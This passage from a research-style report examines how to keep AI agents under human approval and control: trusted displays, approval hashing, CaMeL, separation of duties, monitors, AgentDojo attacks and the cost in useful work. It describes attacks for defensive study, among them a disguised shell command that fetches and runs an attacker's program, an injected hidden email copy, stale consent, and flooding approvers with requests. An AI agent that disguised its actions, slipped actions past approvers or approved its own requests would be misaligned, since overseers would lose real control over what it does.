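Weng adapts this from a rule for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". Banks and makers of hardware wallets follow the rule by sending transaction details to a screen that other software can't tamper with. The rule is harder to follow with agents, because their actions include shell commands that even a trusted program may not be able to interpret. In Weng's example, an agent asks to "apply the recommended editor settings", but the disguised command downloads a program from an attacker's site and runs it. A trusted program can decode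 this command. When it can't work out what a command does, it should label it "uninspectable" and ask the person.

Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, taken from a public catalogue. The prototype let 10.0% through without a prompt, explicitly warned about 405 (about 30%), and marked the other 792 as uninspectable. It also marked 87.0% of a separate set of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable.

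Someone who saw that label on nearly nine in ten normal commands would have little reason to stop at a dangerous one. Weng attributes the frequent labels to the list of trusted programs that can run without a prompt. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but let more misuse through. The prototype also relies on a display that the agent can't reach and a barrier that stops the agent from acting by another route, but it provides neither.

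Trusted displays are easier to build for actions with a few clearly defined fields, such as emails and payments. In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. An attacker makes the agent add a hidden copy to a stranger, and the agent's description doesn't mention it. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw a card that was built from the actual email and listed both recipients.

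With the trusted card, the model approvers caught 98% of the full set of attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. This is strong evidence that an approver needs accurate information, but Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, and a tired person may not read the second address on a card.

### Approving exactly what happens

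An accurate display doesn't help if the action can change after approval. Under European payment rules, when a customer confirms an online payment with a code, the code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

Many tools for building agents lack such a link. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of them and could test eight approval mechanisms for it. Three kept the action fixed and one did so partially. In the other four, someone with access to the paused task, its stored history or a later processing step could change the action after approval.

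Kodathala and colleagues built a system that ties each approval to a hash of the complete request, much as Sambrook and Sovio did for signatures. It stopped every attempt to substitute a different action or reuse an old approval.

For some actions, the complete request is hard to define. Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, uses instructions spread across many files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes a test in which two agent systems had to list the files that an approval should cover and compute a hash for each. The hashes were correct in 61 of 62 records, but for a single Terraform deployment, the systems chose five different sets of files. If an approval leaves out a file that affects the deployment, someone can change that file without invalidating the approval.

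The outside world can also change while the request stays the same. Suppose a manager approves refunds for "all late orders" when 12 orders are late, but 400 are late by the time the refunds go out. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and proposes a trial run of the action so that the person approves its result, in this case 12 named refunds. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check serves a similar purpose.

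### Asking less often

If people become less attentive as prompts accumulate, showing them fewer prompts should make them more attentive to each one. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by running the agent in a sandbox, where it can edit files in its workspace but has no network access by default. The company doesn't report whether users made better decisions about the remaining prompts.

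Another method is to remember the user's earlier decisions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which lets a user approve a bounded set of actions and asks again only when the agent goes beyond it. In a study with 16 people, this let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls proceed without a new prompt, and 15 of the participants preferred it to a simple choice of "allow", "deny" or "always allow". A preference among 16 people is weak evidence of safety, but it does suggest that users will accept more precise choices if they have to make fewer of them.

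Anthropic also offers auto mode, in which a model decides which actions Claude Code may take without asking. Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. According to a 2026 entry in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, it is now the default on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans. This may be sensible for a programmer who would have clicked "approve" anyway, but it means a person no longer decides on each change.

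Fewer prompts would also help against the flood of requests that Wang worried about in AESP. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven tools for a limit on the number of requests in a run and found none. Their own system had such a limit, yet repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver, a result that depends on their assumptions about how people tire.

Changing the approval prompts wouldn't have prevented the incident at Meta. An engineer made the change by following the agent's advice, so it didn't go through an approval screen for the agent's actions.

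### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most if the two people make different mistakes. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers approved 24.2% of harmful requests. If two such reviewers decided independently and both had to approve a request, about 5.9% of harmful requests would get through. The approval rate for harmless requests would also fall, from 85.8% to about 73.6%.

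None of these studies tested pairs of reviewers, and in practice two reviewers are unlikely to be independent. They may have the same training, or one may assume the other has checked. At Bybit, the additional signers all relied on the same falsified page. A second device may add little for a similar reason. Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from moving approval to a phone when a trusted program already controlled the display on the agent's computer. A phone could still help if an attacker took over that computer.

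The second reviewer should therefore get information from somewhere else. For example, when an invoice gives a new bank account, the clerk who phones the supplier shouldn't see the assistant's explanation before the call.

A program can also be the second reviewer. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps. When it could block actions, it cut one agent's rate of harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%. That is better than the volunteers did with any of the screens, although the two tests used different conditions. Like any gate, the monitor can enforce only the restrictions the user has stated.

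Such a check can apply to people as well as agents. Meta could, for instance, require a second approval before anyone gives a large group of staff access to user data. The rule would cover the engineer's change whether the idea came from an AI agent, a colleague or an old manual.

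## How much useful work the restrictions cost

A second approval takes somebody's time, and a gate that blocks bad changes will probably block some good ones too. If these losses are large, companies may drop the restrictions or never adopt them.

### The case for letting models act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern argues that AIs that only advise will lose out to AIs that act, partly for economic reasons. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. If a person's approval takes a share h of the time, removing it makes the process at most 1/(1 − h) times as fast.

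The faster a model works, the more a human step slows the process in relative terms. Suppose an assistant takes a minute to read an invoice, and a clerk takes another minute to check and pay it. Removing the clerk makes the process twice as fast. If a better model reads the invoice in six seconds, removing the clerk makes the process eleven times as fast.

Gwern adds that people who choose among a computer's suggestions may eventually make the results worse. In chess games played with computer help, humans once contributed a lot this way, but from about 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

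By the same formula, approval slows a process only slightly when the review is much shorter than the work. If an agent works on a program for four hours and a programmer reviews the result in ten minutes, removing the review makes the process only about 4% faster. Speed also matters little for an invoice that isn't due until Friday. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

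The rest of the argument is that an AI that can act should give better answers, because it can also choose what to look at, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run. A model with read-only access can still choose which files to search and run experiments in its own workspace, so this objection applies less to read-only access than to designs that hide data from the model that makes the plan.

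AI companies are moving towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, attributes this to user demand and business sense. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says this makes its developers more productive, though the company gives no figure.

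Defenders of advice-only models answer that much of the value comes from analysis and drafting. For example, finding out why a program crashes on large images may take a day, while applying the fix takes a minute. They can also argue that restrictions sometimes increase useful work, because a well-isolated agent can run longer without supervision.

### How researchers measure the cost

Researchers usually give an agent the same tasks with and without a restriction and compare how many it completes. They also measure successful attacks, false refusals (legitimate actions that the system blocks), added delay and the time people spend on approvals. A restriction can do well on one measure by doing badly on another. For example, a gate that sends every request to a person might block no legitimate work but would take up that person's whole day.

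Many studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might have, in four simulated settings:

| Setting | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work with email, calendar and files | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack, a messaging service | 21 | 5 | 105 |
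| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |

Researchers measure useful work by having the agent do each ordinary task without interference. They then plant instructions in the material that the tools return, pairing every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting. These pairings produce the 949 attacks that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used to test AgentCap.

AgentDojo makes experiments easy to run and repeat, but its tasks are short and its tools have clear functions, such as sending an email. An agent that does well on it may do worse on longer tasks with messier software.

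### CaMeL

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops the dual-model pattern into a complete system. Take the earlier request to send a report to the address in Bob's last email. The planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this in simplified form:

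```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Find the email address", email)
report = get_file("report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, then carries out the plan:

1. It fetches Bob's email and, as in the dual-model pattern, has a separate reading model without tools extract the address.
2. It labels the address with its source and with a list of who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on CaMeL, calls these labels "Sources" and "Readers". The report carries labels too.
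3. Before sending the email, it runs a security policy, which is a Python function that examines the labels. A policy could refuse to send a private report to anybody who isn't among its permitted readers.

As with other plans written in advance, an instruction hidden in Bob's email can't add a step. CaMeL adds the labels and policies to deal with a false address, which Willison's original pattern would let through.

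The planner has to write its plan without seeing the data, though. If Bob's email says that the address is in an attachment, CaMeL will open the attachment only if the plan already allowed for that possibility.

### CaMeL with newer models

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful work is lost under these restrictions, using five language models. The tests used AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors might reveal an overheating compressor. A language model grades the results. The researchers excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete because the data didn't exist, which left 112.

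Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points, so the other three must have lost about 27 on average. Stronger models seem better at anticipating what a plan will need.

Most of the failures happened because the planner fixed its plan before seeing any data. In some runs, a specialist agent couldn't find readings for the right machine or dates and returned readings for similar ones. An ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution, but the run continued with the wrong data.

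CaMeL also requires somebody to document the output format of every tool, because its planner has to write code for the output before seeing it. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the output. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider the documentation a modest job that a company has to do only once.

These tests ran without any security policies, so the results measure only the useful work lost by planning without seeing the data. Policies on who may receive what would presumably block some legitimate actions as well.

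To measure security, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. No attacks succeeded against a stricter version, which also keeps outside data separate from instructions when one agent gives work to another. On AssetOpsBench, the stricter version's task completion rate was a further 3.2 points lower.

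The average conceals large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. In this test, CaMeL therefore reduced the useful work GPT-5.5 did without preventing any attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in a large trial. Results also depend heavily on how a test is set up. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's test, about a third of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.4, a slightly older model. CaMeL's main advantage, which a fixed list of attacks can't measure, is that its limit on the agent's actions also applies to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

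### Planning for a screen nobody can see

Blind planning is much harder when an agent works with a mouse and keyboard, because the planner can't see the screen and its plan has to work wherever the buttons are, even if a cookie notice covers them. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for every eventuality. At each step, a vision model describes the screen, another model answers a yes-or-no question about the description, and the answer determines which branch runs next.

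These plans average 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consists of alternatives that never run.

The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a set of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure is based on the system completing 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude had apparently completed without the restriction.

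The system had five attempts at each task, and a task counted as completed if any attempt worked. On the first attempt it completed 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%. Someone using it for real work would have to identify the successful attempt, and repeating an attempt isn't safe if the first one has already paid an invoice. The unrestricted Claude was also limited to 15 steps per task. It scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, well below its published score of 58.1% with 50 steps, so the restricted system might have compared less well with Claude at its best.

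Better engineering can recover some of the loss. The planner completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts when given general instructions, and 35 when given detailed instructions on checking the screen and recovering from failed clicks. But the researchers developed the detailed instructions by studying plans that had succeeded on OSWorld, so the improvement may be smaller with unfamiliar software.

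The system used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as an unrestricted agent. Fides is a similar design that calls the planner again at every step but hides the tools' output from it. It did about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens.

A complete plan has practical benefits too. A person can read and approve it once, before anything happens, instead of approving each click. A company can also run the vision model on its own computers, so the outside provider of the planning model never sees what is on the screen.

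### Separation of duties

CaMeL restricts what the planner sees. Another approach lets the model see everything and puts the restrictions between its decision and the result. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design of this kind on a Windows computer. It follows an old rule of accounting, that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation, and has four roles:

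- The planner drafts an action.
- The gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers, the gate refuses.
- The executor carries out allowed actions, after checking that the approval covers exactly these bytes and that nobody has used it before.
- The auditor regularly reviews a log of everything that happened.

The planner can submit an action as an ordinary text command or as a structured intent. A structured intent names an operation from a fixed list, with full file paths and arguments of the right type. Structured intents are easier for the gate to process because it doesn't have to interpret a command language that allows many ways to write the same operation.

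Jing wrote 313 test cases. Of these, 54 were ordinary tasks, 74 were openly dangerous, and 122 disguised a dangerous action. Another 31 altered an action after its approval or misused an approval, and 32 tested whether the system would still refuse safely with part of it broken. The table shows the results for the 117 disguised actions that could run and for the ordinary tasks.

| Set-up | Disguised actions let through | Ordinary tasks completed |
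|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 98.3% | 100% |
| A gate that checks text commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| All four roles and both formats | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The gate refused none of the 54 ordinary tasks, but the sandbox blocked six because it allowed writing in fewer places. A company could probably avoid some of these refusals by making the two sets of limits match. With so few tasks, the true rate of false refusals could be from about 5% to 22%.

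One of the executor's checks appears to prevent almost no useful work. When the executor began comparing the approved file with the file it was about to run, it blocked 90.3% of the cases that altered actions or misused approvals, up from 61.3%, and no additional ordinary tasks failed.

The bottom row of the table needs more caution because its figures come from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran some of the attacks in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 had an effect. That is close to the simulated rate, but the simulation had predicted that different attacks would succeed. The sandbox does make a large difference. In a separate comparison of 88 attacks, removing it let 45 more run.

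The study also counts a request for human approval as if the action had gone ahead, because an agent might approve its own request. This is a cautious way to count attacks, but it also counts an ordinary task as completed even if somebody had to stop work to approve it. The 11.1% of tasks refused therefore leaves out the time people spend on approvals.

Jing also tried simply telling three language models to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29 of 30 ordinary tasks, but let through 53 of 59 disguised actions under the same counting rule. The models faced fewer cases than the gate did, so the comparison is approximate. Jing is an independent researcher who ran all the tests on one computer, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

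### Writing and maintaining the rules

Somebody has to write a gate's rules before the gate can save any time. Jing's policy has 17 rules, while the policies that Santos-Grueiro wrote for CXI cover 149 fields. Neither number shows how long the writing took.

The effort is easiest to justify when a task repeats. Suppose a company spends 40 hours writing rules for paying invoices and two hours a month updating them, and each automatic payment saves a clerk three minutes. The company recovers the initial 40 hours after 800 invoices and needs another 40 invoices a month to cover the updates. For a task done twice a year, having a model draft the change and a person make it would take less time than writing and maintaining rules.

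Software could save some of this work by deriving the rules from each request, but injected text might manipulate the software, as in the example of issue 745. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest developing policy languages for different kinds of agent, precise enough for a program to calculate how each new rule changes what the agent can do overall, but this is still a research problem.

Rules and the software that enforces them also need testing for excessive strictness. A programming error in Jing's gate made it reject every request of two types, which disabled two features but looked like good security in the overall results. Tests that consist only of attacks would never find such a fault. A company therefore needs a set of legitimate tasks that must still work, and should rerun them whenever it changes the rules.

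### Waiting for each change

Delay depends mostly on how many times an agent has to wait for the result of one change before it can decide on the next:

added delay ≈ number of dependent changes × waiting time for each

An agent can submit labels for 50 bug reports together and wait once, because the labels don't depend on each other. Repairing a failed build may take many dependent changes, and the agent has to wait after each one to see which tests fail before it submits the next.

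With an empty log, Jing's gate took 4 to 6 milliseconds per decision, which adds about a tenth of a second to 20 changes that each depend on the one before. If a person has to approve each change and takes ten minutes to respond each time, the same 20 changes take an extra three hours and 20 minutes.

GitHub Agentic Workflows holds an agent's proposals until its job ends, so an agent that needs to see the result of a proposal has to continue in a later run. Restarting takes time, and the new run has only the notes the workflow kept. Letting the agent experiment freely in its own workspace avoids many of these restarts, because it can run the tests there and propose only the finished repair. That won't work if the result depends on something outside the workspace, such as a supplier's reply.

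A fast gate can slow down as its log grows. With 50,000 entries in the log, Jing's software took 164 milliseconds to look up a recent approval. Jing estimates that the log would reach that size within a month or two in a system making a few hundred decisions a day. Changing the software to read the log backwards cut the lookup time to less than a millisecond.

### Benchmarks and live use

All these figures for completed tasks and blocked attacks come from benchmarks. The evidence from live use comes mostly from vendors and describes how people use agents, not how much work gets done. For example, Anthropic's figures show that its sandbox spared Claude Code users many interruptions, but not whether those users completed more work.

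Anthropic offers a container in which Claude Code can run without anyone approving individual actions, and says a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to the live system. It also says that code in the Claude chat service runs in a temporary container that can't reach the user's own files, which limits both the possible damage and what Claude can do.

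Strong isolation caused problems in Claude Cowork. The whole agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop that runs the agent outside the virtual machine but kept code execution inside. It also had to move out some tools that needed to communicate with other programs on the user's computer. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators now have to rely on logs exported afterwards.

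Peters-Gill, Foerster, Jing and their colleagues all tested self-contained tasks whose results a program or model could grade. None tested projects that last for weeks, work that several people share, or negotiations in which the other side responds. They also didn't record how long people spent writing policies, answering requests or correcting mistakes.

The largest gap is that none of these benchmarks measures how much useful work is lost when a model can only read and recommend, because the agent works alone in all of them. To measure this, researchers would have to give one group of workers a model that only advises and another group a model that can act, then compare the finished work and the hours each group needed, including time to repair any damage.
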